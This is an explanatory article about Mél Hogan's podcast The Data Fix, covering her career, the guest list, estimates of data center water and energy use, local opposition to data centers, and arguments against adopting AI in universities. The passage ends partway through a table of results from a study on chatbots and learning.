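# The Data Fix: Mél Hogan's podcast interviews on technology, ecology and AI

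## The podcast, its host and its guests

*The Data Fix with Dr. Mél Hogan* is a Canadian interview podcast about data, artificial intelligence (AI) and the environment. Its host and editor, Mél Hogan, is an associate professor of film and media at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. She launched the show in January 2023 and released episode 95 on 30 November 2026. In a typical episode, she interviews one guest for about an hour, most often an academic whose work criticizes the technology industry. The audience appears to be small. In spring 2026, when the show had 81 episodes, its page on the podcast directory Rephonic showed 33 listener ratings and a rank of 205 in Apple's Canadian chart for education podcasts.

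### Hogan's career

Hogan works in environmental media, the study of media technologies through the materials, energy and land they depend on. Since 2012 she has concentrated on data centers, the buildings full of servers that store data and run online services, including AI models. On her website, Hogan describes moving often during her career, "maybe too much". She studied at Acadia University in Nova Scotia, trained in graphic design in Ottawa, and took her graduate degrees at Concordia University in Montréal. Her doctorate was in "research-creation", a Canadian format in which making art or media is part of the research. She then worked in Colorado and Chicago before taking a post at the University of Calgary in 2016. According to Monoskop's wiki entry *Mél Hogan*, this was the first position at a Canadian university to focus specifically on media studies and the environment.

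This earlier work already covered much of the podcast's later subject matter. In 2019 Hogan and Sean Willett released a podcast series, *The Data Center Industrial Complex*. She has also led a project, with a grant from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, on storing data in DNA rather than in machines that need a lot of water and power. She also wrote about death. An older profile, Feminist Media Studio's *Mél Hogan*, describes her research subjects as data centers, "death in the cloud" and genomic media, and lists a 2021 piece on the promise of a queer afterlife online.

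In 2019 Hogan founded the Environmental Media Lab at Calgary, a mostly virtual network that offered graduate students month-long online residencies. Most likely the lab is no longer active and she no longer directs it. Calgary's Faculty of Arts supported the lab for five years, which would have run out around 2024, and the lab's page on her own website is now headed *EML [archive]*. In GIV's *BIO : Mél Hogan*, on the website of a Montréal video organization, she is already at Queen's and still calls herself the lab's director, but Queen's University's newer profile, *Mél Hogan*, does not mention the lab.

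Hogan still edits *Heliotrope*, an online journal of experimental writing that began at the lab. Tessa J. Brown manages and co-edits it. Hogan calls the journal and the podcast "unaffiliated, independent projects", so *The Data Fix* is not a Queen's University publication.

### How the show works

Hogan originally described *The Data Fix with Dr. Mél Hogan* as a series of conversations with "scholars, thinkers and feelers". She edits them minimally and wants them to be an archive of the "collective thinking and feeling" that goes into a larger undertaking she calls the Data Fix project. She told GIV that she hopes to build a community around podcasting as a tool for research as well as for storytelling. The minimal editing suits the research purpose, since leaving in hesitations can help preserve a record of how people were thinking in 2023.

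Each episode's title is one word and the guest's name, as in "Thirsty, with Shaolei Ren" and "Borders, with Petra Molnar". Hogan chooses the word and sometimes explains it. She writes in *The Data Fix with Dr. Mél Hogan* that she considered "feral", "excess", "collective" and "uninvited" for her November 2026 conversation with Marina Otero, who researches data centers. She settled on "Mourning", which she thought best caught the feeling of the moment.

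She publishes show notes with every episode, which name the guest and the subject and usually list the works they discussed. The lists vary widely in length. The notes to an episode on chatbot companions have eighteen links, from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on the early chatbot ELIZA to radio documentaries, while the notes to Ren's episode have none. Most episodes run between 45 and 75 minutes. Three from the summer of 2026 run longer, up to 85 minutes, and two of those are panels.

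In early 2023 Hogan released an episode about every ten days. Since late November 2023 the gap has averaged sixteen days, but it has varied. She released an episode every Monday in January 2025 and none between 25 August and 20 October of that year. The time between recording and release has also shortened, from commonly about two months in the winter of 2023–24 to sometimes three days in 2026.

A few episodes differ from the rest. In March 2026 Hogan interviewed someone who asked her to withhold their name and alter their voice so that they could talk openly about using a chatbot at work. She interviewed the policy expert Sonja Solomun before a live audience at Carleton University in Ottawa. Another episode is a recording of a roundtable at Concordia. The episode after it grew out of a panel at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania. Hogan explains in the notes that she listened to the panel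 over Zoom and then invited the available panelists onto the show.

### Who the guests are

The 68 episodes from 27 November 2023 to 30 November 2026, numbers 28 to 95, have 99 guests between them. A count by head would give the panels too much weight, because the Concordia and Swarthmore episodes alone account for thirteen people. Counting each episode once instead, under the role in which its guests appear, gives this division:

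| Role of the guests | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars outside computer science and engineering | 42 | Jennifer Holt on cloud policy, Wendy H. Wong on data and human rights |
| Campaigners, union organizers and policy advocates | 8 | Shannon Wait of the Alphabet Workers Union |
| Artists, designers, photographers and filmmakers | 7 | Joana Chicau on dance and data |
| Journalists, editors and critics | 5 | Paris Marx, host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* |
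| Computer scientists and engineers | 3 | Shaolei Ren on water use |
| Others | 3 | a university integrity officer, an organizer from AI Safety Camp, the anonymous chatbot user |

Some guests fit more than one category. Eryk Salvaggio, grouped here with the critics, is also an artist. Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, whom Rephonic lists as computational cognitive scientists, could arguably go with the technical researchers. Moving such guests would change a row by two or three, but about six in ten episodes would still feature scholars from fields such as media studies, geography, philosophy and political science.

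Hogan presents none of these guests as a spokesperson for a company that builds AI models or data centers, or as someone who thinks the industry does more good than harm. A few do have some connection to the industry or its technology. Wait organizes workers at Google's parent company. Three researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced chatbots, came on in March 2024 to discuss how their field had changed and what they hoped it would become. The artist Tobias Williams talked about teaching art with generative AI around, which Hogan calls "weird, and sometimes wonderful". Listeners will therefore hear critics disagree about remedies, but will have to look elsewhere for the industry's own case.

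The mix of guests has also changed over time. The three episodes with computer scientists and engineers all came out before February 2025, while the eight with campaigners and advocates all date from June 2025 or later.

Many of the guests are people Hogan already knew or whose work she builds on. She introduces the media scholar Leslie R. Shade as a "dear friend and colleague". The rhetoric scholar Dustin Edwards wrote an article with her on the making of critical data center studies (research on the politics, labor and environmental effects of data centers). Hogan (2025) lists it among the readings in *Damage, with Dustin Edwards*. In *Regulated, with Jennifer Holt*, Hogan (2024) writes that Holt's work "significantly shaped my own". Anne Pasek, who studies how people count digital emissions, sat on the Environmental Media Lab's advisory board. She and three other past guests, Blair Attard-Frost,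 Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal and Steven Gonzalez Monserrate, appear with Hogan in Mattering Press' *Author Biographies* for the book *Predictions*.

### From digital humans to data centers

Hogan's original description of the podcast focused on a narrower subject, "digital humans", by which she means chatbots, holograms, deepfakes (synthetic recordings that imitate real people), AI images and videos, and technology that "revives the dead". Her first guest was Sarah T. Roberts, an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies the workers who screen posts for social media companies. Roberts, too, was on the lab's advisory board.

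Two other early guests spoke directly about the dead. Tamara Kneese discussed death online, the subject of her 2023 book *Death Glitch: How Techno-Solutionism Fails Us in This Life and Beyond*. In *Tamara Kneese on Death in the Digital Platform Age*, an interview about the book, Hannabach (2023) talked with her about how platforms built around planned obsolescence shape the experience of life and death. A memorial page, for example, lasts only as long as some company finds it worth running. Tonia Sutherland spoke about resurrection. Her 2023 book *Resurrecting the Black Body* deals with what happens when images and records of dead Black people keep circulating, or when technology reanimates the dead, and whether they have a right to be forgotten.

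Hogan already saw the subjects of these episodes as connected to server buildings and water permits. A chatbot that imitates a dead parent is a set of files on a server, and somebody has to power and cool that server for as long as the imitation lasts. Her research profile listed both "death in the cloud" and data centers before the podcast existed. When the show later turned toward data centers, it returned to a subject she had been studying since 2012.

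The turn was gradual. By the end of 2023 Hogan was already interviewing people about microchips in cars and the environmental effects of AI. Between December 2024 and March 2025 she made three episodes about AI or cheating in schools and universities. Of the 22 episodes she released in 2026, six are mainly about data centers, and four of those are about organized opposition to them.

Hogan never entirely dropped the subject of digital humans, and in September 2026 she returned to chatbots with the philosopher Jill Fellows. Her emphasis had changed. The original description is about the "significance of living in a world of data", while in the notes to the Fellows episode Hogan warns that anyone who talks to these chatbots enters "a relationship with a corporation" whose bottom line is money, not the user's wellbeing.

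Hogan was slower to change her description of the show. The original text was still in the podcast's feed on 31 August 2026, when Podstatus' *The Data Fix with Dr. Mél Hogan* recorded episode 89. By the end of November the show's own page carried the tagline "a lefty pod about perpetual tech promises", which drops the digital humans and the language of thinking and feeling. The political label is new, but GIV had already published Hogan's account of the show, in which she and her guests discuss what Big Tech has promised and how people imagine the future. On the social network Bluesky, in *Mél Hogan / The Data Fix*, she likewise describes herself as interested in "the meanings we make of perpetual tech promises". Most of the criticism is in the word "perpetual", which implies that nobody ever has to keep the promises.

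### What the title means

Hogan does not define "data fix" in the show's description, her profiles or the notes to the episodes since November 2023. She comes closest in the notes to a July 2025 conversation with the philosopher Paul Schütze, where she writes of the moment "when technology becomes the fix that needs fixing". My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Data Fix* reproduces these notes. The two discussed "sustainable AI", the idea that AI can be made green and can help with climate change, which Hogan calls marketing language for one of the most extractive industries.

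That points to the "technological fix," an idea the American physicist Alvin Weinberg argued for in the 1960s. He thought that where changing people's behavior is slow and hard, engineers might reduce the problem without doing so. Critics of this thinking later used the term "tech solutionism," which the writer Evgeny Morozov made popular in 2013, for the habit of treating social or ecological problems as ones that new technology will solve. Kneese uses the word "solutionism" in her subtitle.

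The complaint is also that applying a technical solution means first restating the problem in a form the technology can handle, usually as something to measure and optimize. This leaves out whatever does not fit that form, such as who owns the land or who profits, so the solution may meet its own targets while the original problem continues. Matthew Archer's book *Unsustainable*, the subject of an April 2024 episode, gives the example of companies that measure their sustainability with metrics they have chosen themselves. In the episode notes, Hogan says that framing sustainability as a technical issue "has been and continues to be a failure".

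Some technical fixes do work, though, and people can use the word "solutionism" to dismiss a useful tool without examining it. Hogan does not exclude such tools from the show. In the notes to Ren's episode she writes, without apparent disapproval, that researchers like Ren "propose solutions for a more sustainable future for AI". The title therefore fits a suspicion of technical fixes better than a rejection of all of them.

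### Telling Hogan's views from her guests'

It is easy to confuse an interviewer's opinions with her guests'. The best evidence of Hogan's own opinions is the work she has signed, including her articles and essays, and statements such as the one in her Queen's University profile, where she says she will supervise only students who use no generative AI in writing their theses. But she shares responsibility for co-written articles, and an article from 2015 may not reflect her current opinion.

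Show notes come next because Hogan writes them, but they mix her views with her guests'. She attributes a claim to Michael Richardson when she writes that he "argues" for a radical rethinking of witnessing, but gives her own judgment when she calls Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine* "the best argument against 'AI' that I've seen". Her wording can also reveal her view without an "I". She credits the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna with helping people understand AI "for the con that it is", which shows that she thinks it is a con too. Other sentences are unattributed. A warning in the notes to the episode with Guest and van Rooij, that AI will hollow out first universities and then society, is safest to read as a summary of the guests' views.

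Hogan praises her guests generously, so her praise is weak evidence about them. Within two months in 2026, she wrote that Salvaggio and the economist Cecilia Rikap each explain their subject better than anyone.

The choice of any single guest is the weakest evidence of Hogan's own views. In October 2024 she interviewed Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp, a program for people who want to work on the dangers of advanced AI, but the invitation alone does not show that she believes in that movement's ideas. The lack of any defender of the industry in sixty-eight episodes is some evidence of her views, and it is consistent with the word "lefty" in her tagline. But friendship and shared projects explain part of the guest list, and Hogan has not published the names of people who turned her down.

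## Data centers: measuring, reforming or opposing them

Hogan studies data centers herself, and her guests disagree about what to do with them. Engineers and policy researchers want to measure how much water and energy data centers use and make companies publish the results. Other scholars think such figures mislead, either because companies choose them or because they measure the wrong thing. In 2026 Hogan also began inviting people who want to stop data centers from being built.

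Much of the disagreement is about cooling. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Evaporating water does this efficiently. Dry cooling needs no water but takes more electricity, and most power plants evaporate water too, so a company can save water at its own site and cause more evaporation somewhere else.

### Hogan on the Utah Data Center

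Hogan wrote about data centers' water use in a 2015 article, "Data Flows and Water Woes: The Utah Data Center". The article examined the surveillance data center that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built in Bluffdale, Utah, one of the driest states in the country. Roberts (2015), who years later became the podcast's first guest, interviewed her about it in *Data Flows and Water Woes*.

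Hogan told Roberts that data consumption was growing at a rate that "cannot be materially supported". She called the renewable energy efforts of Facebook, Apple and Google "noteworthy" but thought they drew attention away from consumption. Activists had tried to get the NSA's water supply shut off, and Hogan argued that people who understand both resource policy and communication networks can intervene politically in this way. She urged other scholars to document and map data centers. By the time she, Dustin Edwards and Zane Griffin Talley Cooper wrote "The making of critical data center studies", enough people had taken up this work to form a field.

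The water figures for the NSA center in Bluffdale are now public. The *Salt Lake Tribune* requested records from Utah's water utilities and reported with Grist that the center used 126 million gallons between October 2024 and September 2025, enough to meet the indoor needs of nearly 800 households for a year. The center averaged 345,000 gallons a day, about a fifth of the pumping capacity reported in the press before it opened. By comparison, one golf resort in southern Utah used 307 million gallons in a year.

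Hogan was right that a secretive agency depends on a public water supply and that this gives the public some leverage. Her larger claim has held up less well, because the industry has grown enormously since 2015 without yet reaching the material limit she described.

### The water in one answer

Sasha Luccioni, a computer scientist and a guest in the show's first year, calculated with two colleagues the carbon emissions from training BLOOM, an open language model. The electricity for the final training run caused about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Including the manufacture of the equipment and the power it drew while idle brought the total to about 50 tonnes. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only one needs to know what it covers.

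Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, faced the same choice with water. Hogan (2024), in *Thirsty, with Shaolei Ren*, writes that big technology companies did not yet disclose their water use, so researchers like him took up the work. He set out his method with Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*. For each answer from a chatbot, they calculate:

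water = *E* × (*S* + *P* × *G*)

*E* is the electricity the servers use. *S* is the water that evaporates at the data center per kilowatt-hour, and *G* is the water that evaporates at power plants per kilowatt-hour. *P* is the building's total electricity use, including cooling and lighting, divided by *E*.

Their example is GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which the first ChatGPT was developed. They assume that a medium-length answer uses 0.004 kilowatt-hours. For Microsoft's American data centers *S* is 0.55 liters and *P* is 1.17, and for the American grid *G* is 3.14 liters. The data center evaporates 0.004 × 0.55 liters, or 2.2 milliliters. The power plants evaporate 0.004 × 1.17 × 3.14 liters, or 14.7 milliliters, which is nearly seven-eighths of the total.

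| Answer | On-site water (ml) | Power-plant water (ml) | Total (ml) | Answers per half-liter bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, US average | 2.2 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 30 |
| GPT-3, Texas | 1.0 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 66 |
| GPT-3, Arizona | 6.5 | 23.4 | 29.9 | 17 |
| GPT-3, Washington State | 3.8 | 43.7 | 47.5 | 11 |
| Google's Gemini, median text prompt | 0.26 | about 0.75 | about 1 | about 490 |

Washington ranks worst partly because most of its power comes from dams, and the method counts evaporation from their reservoirs. People who think the reservoirs would exist even without power generation would count less of that evaporation.

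The Gemini row combines two sources. Google reports 0.26 milliliters for a median text prompt, but *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, points out that this covers only cooling water at the site. It therefore shouldn't be compared with Ren's total of 16.9 milliliters. The comparable GPT-3 figure is 2.2 milliliters, about eight times Google's. Google also reports that the prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, and multiplying that by Ren's value for American power plants adds about 0.75 milliliters.

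Most of the drop comes from a lower figure for electricity. Ren's group assumed 4 watt-hours an answer, and Google reports about a seventeenth of that. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Ren's request has up to 800 words of input and at least 150 words of output, while Google's median prompt may be much shorter. A median also gives no extra weight to people who keep AI agents running for hours. Li and colleagues cite tests in which Falcon-180B, a model about the size of GPT-3, used 16 watt-hours for a medium-length request, which by their method would be about 68 milliliters of water. Companies could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the average and spread of energy use per request and letting an outside auditor check the figures.

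### Annual totals and hot days

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper that Ren co-wrote, projects that in 2030 data centers will take 0.6 to 1.1% of the water that American public systems withdraw. They will account for 4 to 7% of the water those systems lose for good, a higher share because data centers evaporate about three quarters of what they take. Both shares are modest for a large industry.

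A data center strains a water system most on the hottest days, when it often uses six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. The utility has to build its pipes and treatment plants for those days. Servers drawing 100 megawatts, a small load by current AI standards, can need between 0.5 and 2.5 million gallons a day at the peak. In the last national survey, from 2006, the average American water system had 0.72 million gallons a day to spare. When a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water".

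Han and colleagues estimate that data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if they keep using water as they did in 2024. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. If companies cut their water use per unit of computing by a tenth each year, data centers would need 227 to 604 million. The new capacity would cost on the order of $10 billion, which the AI industry could easily pay but many towns could not. Han and colleagues recommend that companies report their peak water use and pay for enough new capacity to leave the host town with as much as it had before. They take no position on whether anyone should build data centers.

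A data center's effect on water scarcity also depends on its location. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), the American West and Southwest have about 20% of US servers but account for around 70% of the industry's water scarcity footprint, which gives more weight to water used where it is scarcer.

Rebecca Kilberg, Mary-Clare Bosco and Jonathan Gilmour, who appeared on the podcast in June 2025, approach the same problem through policy. Hogan's notes link to a commentary urging data centers to disclose their water use for the sake of the Great Salt Lake. Such urging may be needed in Utah, where the city of Eagle Mountain agreed with Meta in 2018 to keep the monthly water use of its data center confidential and to alert the company whenever someone asked for its records. Meta does publish an annual figure, which more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to 35 million gallons.

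Jill Koford, a Republican state representative in Utah, has sponsored a bill that would make data centers report their water use to the state. The state would then publish the combined figures without naming any facility. The totals would show how much of the state's water the industry uses. But a resident of Eagle Mountain who wants to know whether the town will have enough water in a hot July would need the daily figures for one building.

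### What the figures leave out

In *The World Wide Web of Carbon* (2023), Anne Pasek, Hunter Vaughan and Nicole Starosielski doubt that researchers can ever settle the global figure for the digital sector's emissions. They attribute the contradictions between existing estimates to six problems of method, including poor access to company data, disagreement about what to include, and averages taken over regions with very different power grids. Their alternative, relational footprinting, ties each figure to its context, such as a particular cable or building and the grid that supplies it. Ren's results support this approach, since the same GPT-3 answer takes six times as much water in Washington as in Texas.

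Pasek is also wary of online calculators that estimate the carbon emissions from sending an email or watching a video. In her zine *Getting Into Fights with Data Centers*, she writes that how much carbon a single consumer action emits is "often the wrong question to ask".

Matthew Archer complains that companies measure what they consider worth measuring, and their reporting on water fits this closely. Operators commonly report liters per kilowatt-hour, averaged over a year. Han and colleagues found values from 0.10 to 1.36 among five of the largest American operators in 2024. A company can reach the low end by switching to dry cooling, which uses more electricity just when the grid is under the most strain. When a company is at the high end, a water utility can't predict the summer peak from the annual average.

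Paul Schütze objects to the goal of "sustainable AI" itself. In *The Impacts of AI Futurism*, which Hogan (2025) lists in *Control, with Paul Schütze*, he looks beyond the resources AI consumes to the belief in technological progress behind it. He thinks this belief distracts people from the climate crisis. If he is right, a more efficient data center could even do harm by making it easier to justify building more of them. Ren's group expects total water use to keep rising even if each request takes less, which gives his view some support.

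His argument would be much weaker if AI prevented more emissions elsewhere than data centers cause. Showing that would require a credible estimate of what emissions would have been without AI, which a company's list of green projects doesn't provide. Pasek and Archer's views are easier to reconcile with those of the people who measure data centers. Critics know what Google's figure of 0.26 milliliters leaves out because Ren's group had already worked out what a fuller count includes.

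Even that count is incomplete. Ren's method includes the water used to make chips and servers, but he and his co-authors had to leave it out of the GPT-3 estimate for lack of public data. The amount could be large, as Apple attributes 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain. Mining comes even earlier in the supply chain. Hogan discussed copper mines with Edwards, and talked with Lisa Yin Han about how people come to value the seabed as a source of minerals. Figures in liters or tonnes also don't measure the hum of data centers, which Trent Wintermeier studies. He and Hogan talked about people living nearby who feel the sound through their limbs as well as hearing it.

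### Keeping the buildings from going up

In March 2026 Hogan released a conversation with Daisy Maldonado, Annie Ersinghaus and Gilberto Manzanarez about two data center projects in the US borderlands. Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI site in New Mexico, draws on groundwater along the Rio Grande. The other, in California's Imperial Valley, would be the largest in the state. In the episode notes, which My Podcast Data reproduces, Hogan writes that both are going up "against the will of local residents".

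That summer Hogan gave three episodes in a row to opponents of data centers, including campaigners from Lorneville, New Brunswick, and Ypsilanti, Michigan. She clearly sympathizes with them. She writes that data centers are "seen as monstrosities by those who know how much humanity stands to lose", and her use of "know" implies that she agrees.

The opponents' best argument is about consent, and it holds whether or not data centers use more water than farms. Matthew Shaw of the Coalition for Responsible Data Center Development, a guest in July 2026, objects in OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026) to deals, made under non-disclosure agreements, that put giant buildings next to homes and subsidize them with 90% tax cuts. The promised jobs are often disappointing too. According to the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, many are temporary construction work, and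 one Indiana utility's own report shows that data centers create a hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries.

Opposition can also lead to the disclosure and redesign that reformers want. Waging Nonviolence (2026) describes how campaigners in Uruguay went to court in 2022 to find out what Google was planning. They learned that its cooling system would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day from an already severely strained supply. Google went ahead only after agreeing to a smaller project without water cooling.

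Estimates of the movement's size depend on what one counts. Shaw's coalition published its Data Center Opposition Report in April 2026 with two other groups, Evitable and Together Against AI. They searched Facebook for local groups opposing data centers and added up the membership each group displayed. They found 268 groups in 37 states, with about 368,000 members, up from about 76,000 in December 2025. The total rose nearly fivefold, but the researchers claim only a fourfold rise because some of the groups they added after December already existed then.

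They acknowledge other gaps. OK Energy Today's *Growing data center opposition* (2026) quotes their estimate that they find at most 70% of the Facebook groups that exist, and they leave out people who organize offline or on other platforms. Other errors inflate the count, since someone who belongs to two groups is counted twice, and a member may be a reporter, a developer or a curious neighbor. "More than 360,000 Americans" is therefore better read as a count of memberships.

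Data Center Watch, which tracks the same movement more broadly, counted 833 active groups in 49 states in the first quarter of 2026. Adjusting the coalition's count of 268 for the groups it expects to have missed gives a little under 400, so the rest of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a group. Data Center Watch also found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects that quarter, worth about $130 billion. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Data center hate is snowballing* that this already exceeded the setbacks of the whole previous year. In November, conservation groups asked for a halt to data centers on public lands, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

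A delayed project may still go ahead, though, and a developer who gives up in one county may build in the next. Residents who keep a project out of their area have succeeded even if it is built elsewhere, but anyone who opposes it on climate grounds needs to know how many of the 75 projects moved. A count of blocked projects doesn't show this.

### Masley's objection

In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a podcast interview from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Bateman and Masley, 2026), the writer Andy Masley says he thinks most of the alarm is mistaken. He estimates that a person would have to send roughly 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts a day to add 1% to their emissions and water use. He is right about personal use, even by Ren's higher figures, which put twenty GPT-3 answers at a third of a liter of water, far less than one toilet flush. Pasek, too, thinks single consumer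 actions are often the wrong thing to count.

Masley has also found real errors. Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that a planned data center in Chile would use a thousand times as much water as a city of 88,000 people. The city had given its figure in cubic meters, and Hao had read it as liters. After Masley pointed this out, the publisher issued a correction. He estimates that the data center would use 10 to 20% as much water as the city, which is still a great deal for one building.

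Masley makes one mistake of his own, at least in the machine-made transcript. Hao had compared AI's water use with half of the United Kingdom's, based on a projection for 2027 by Ren's group. Masley objects that about 97% of that water returns to its source unaffected, but by the group's own numbers the share is about 91%. The 97% is closer to the share of the water that power plants withdraw. His main point still holds, because the comparison with the United Kingdom is about water withdrawn, most of which returns.

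He advises communities to compare a data center with a factory, a farm or a golf course, as a city planner would. Many existing sites, including the NSA's, look ordinary by that comparison. He adds that Loudoun County in Northern Virginia gets about $1.3 billion a year in tax from data centers, roughly half its tax base, while they use about 10% of its water and 3% of its land. Stephen Voss, a November 2026 guest, photographs effects in the same region that the tax figures don't measure. Hogan quotes a description of the buildings there colliding with "homes, forests, cemeteries, and history".

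Masley concedes more than the interview's title suggests. He calls the air pollution from Elon Musk's data center unacceptable and says a constant low hum would drive him crazy. But a planner who followed his advice and looked only at annual shares would miss the summer peak, which Newton County could not supply. A data center's size can also matter. New Lines Magazine reports that Utah's 35 existing data centers use a fraction of a percent of the state's water and calls fears about them largely overblown, but it treats the proposed 9-gigawatt Stratos project as "a different beast".

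In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected, according to Asianet Newsable, that data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. That would be around 3% of the world's electricity. It is hard to call that share the main cause of climate change, but it is also hard to dismiss electricity use that doubles in about five years. Han and colleagues cite a projection that data centers will use 6.7 to 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023.

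A speaker in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* cites the agency as saying that AI will use as much energy as Japan within two years, but the agency said in January 2024 that data centers and cryptocurrency together could use as much electricity as Japan by 2026. It now expects data centers to reach about that level in 2030. It does not think companies will build every project they have announced, because several regional grids could not supply them.

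The effect of data centers on household electricity bills is the least settled question. Masley cites research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which the states that added the most data centers had some of the smallest increases in residential prices. Heatmap reports that rates are higher in the areas where companies are building, though the industry disputes that it is solely to blame. Both findings can be true, since a state average includes millions of customers who live nowhere near a data center. To find the cause, researchers would have to track bills at a single utility before and after a data center connects, and separate the cost of the lines and power plants built for it from other causes of price increases.

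## Refusing AI in universities and daily life

Some residents resist AI by fighting data centers, while other guests on *The Data Fix* oppose its use, above all in universities. They want universities to stop buying AI products, not just individuals to stop using them, and they want universities to stop acting as if someone had already made the decision for them.

### The university's own values

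Chris Gilliard, a critic of surveillance technology, talked with Hogan in December 2024 about AI's spread through universities. In the notes, Hogan gives four reasons for universities to be wary: companies made the technology from stolen material, they rely on "colonial labour practices", the output is racist, misogynist and transphobic, and the technology is terrible for the environment. She points out that universities claim to fight all of these things. The wording is Hogan's, and she presents the reasons as facts rather than as Gilliard's opinions, though he may well agree with all of them.

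Her argument works even if chatbots are useful, because a university that condemns exploitative labor contradicts itself by paying for it. But universities also buy laptops and plane tickets, so consistency alone is no reason to single out AI. Hogan could answer that turning down a new product is easier than giving up one that everybody depends on, though that answer was stronger in 2024 than it is now.

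Her four reasons also differ in strength. One person's chatbot use does little environmental damage, even if the industry's total is growing fast. A court has partly supported the charge of theft. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

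Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, has a different complaint about academics who oppose AI by appealing to university values such as sustainability and openness. He thinks they should defend those values explicitly instead of attacking AI. A university could address his concern and much of Hogan's by setting labor and environmental conditions for all its suppliers.

In January 2025 Charles Logan, who writes about educational technology, discussed how professors can refuse AI and teach students to resist it. He and Hogan also wondered whether "AI-proofing" the classroom is the right response. AI-proofing usually means changing assignments so that a chatbot can't do them, for example by bringing back handwritten exams. This may protect the exam without addressing why students wanted to use the chatbot. Kane Murdoch, a university integrity officer whose episode came out that March,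 deals with students who pay other people to do their work, as students did long before ChatGPT. He sees such cheating as a sign that students are not learning.

### Guest and colleagues' case

In September 2025, eighteen researchers, most of them in the Netherlands, released the position paper *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*. Three of them, Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and Andrea Reyes Elizondo, were Hogan's guests in an episode she released in March 2026. Guest, Suarez and colleagues argue in the paper that universities are repeating the mistake they made when they accepted the reasoning of the tobacco and petroleum industries. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest recalls that tobacco companies used university research they had subsidized to claim that their products were healthy. Van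 Rooij adds that the AI industry now funds much of the academic research on AI.

Guest and colleagues' next premise is that the term "AI" is ambiguous. It can mean a field of study or a piece of software, so a university that announces it is adopting AI has not said what it is buying. They think the industry prefers this ambiguity and uses terms like "generative AI" to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny.

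They also reject the idea that adoption is inevitable, because if it were, there would be nothing to debate. They deny that all students are cheating and that all students need AI. Guest told Radboud University that large numbers of students would support banning ChatGPT and similar tools. A student may use a chatbot because everyone else does and still prefer that nobody did, so Guest's claim could be consistent with the Higher Education Policy Institute's 2025 survey, which found that 92% of British undergraduates used AI.

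The last premise is that AI harms the people who use it. Guest says students who learn through automation won't be able to solve problems when something breaks. The conclusion is that universities should counter the industry's marketing and protect independent thought.

In practice, Guest and colleagues would hold AI to five principles of research integrity:

- **Honesty:** researchers disclose any use of AI.
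- **Scrupulousness:** they use a product only for scientific purposes for which someone has validated it.
- **Transparency:** the technology is open source and its results are reproducible.
- **Independence:** AI companies' agendas do not bias the research.
- **Responsibility:** the use harms no people, animals or environment and breaks no laws.

Replication Index's *Against the "Against"* (2025), a reply written with ChatGPT's help, objects that the paper treats every use of AI as uncritical. The paper's five principles do allow critical use, since an open and properly tested tool could meet them. But the best-known commercial chatbots would fail on transparency alone, so the paper's demands are much stricter than the word "uncritical" in its title suggests.

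The Radboud researchers' 2025 claim that AI could not produce real academic work has held up poorly, because AI systems have since proved important mathematical theorems. The rest of the case doesn't depend on that claim. If anything, universities have more reason to worry about their independence when the tools are good enough to rely on.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls prohibition unrealistic and recommends that universities train young researchers to use AI in ways that add to their thinking. It also recommends that universities audit the models scientists use, which Guest's group could easily support. The two sides differ more over coursework. An *Open Letter* (2025) to Dutch universities opposes uncritical use of AI. One of its demands, as summarized in Telescoper's *On the Uncritical Adoption of "AI" in Academia*, is to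 ban AI in student assignments "in the same way we ban essay mills". Few people think universities should allow essay mills just because some students who use them are never caught. But a free chatbot is far easier to use and harder to detect, so a ban without supervised exams would mostly restrain honest students.

### Does using AI weaken thinking?

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) defines AI broadly, as any relationship in which a device seems to do some of a person's cognitive work. The device may enhance the person's skill, replace some of the work without affecting the skill, or displace the skill. A calculator displaces addition for a child who hasn't learned to add, but it saves an adult time without any loss of skill.

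Guest puts typical chatbots in the harmful category and cites *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. They randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand students in total, to practice mathematics in one of three ways. One group had only books and notes, another had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and the third had a version instructed to give hints and withhold answers. All the students then took an exam without help.

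| Group | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot giving hints | 127% higher | no significant difference |

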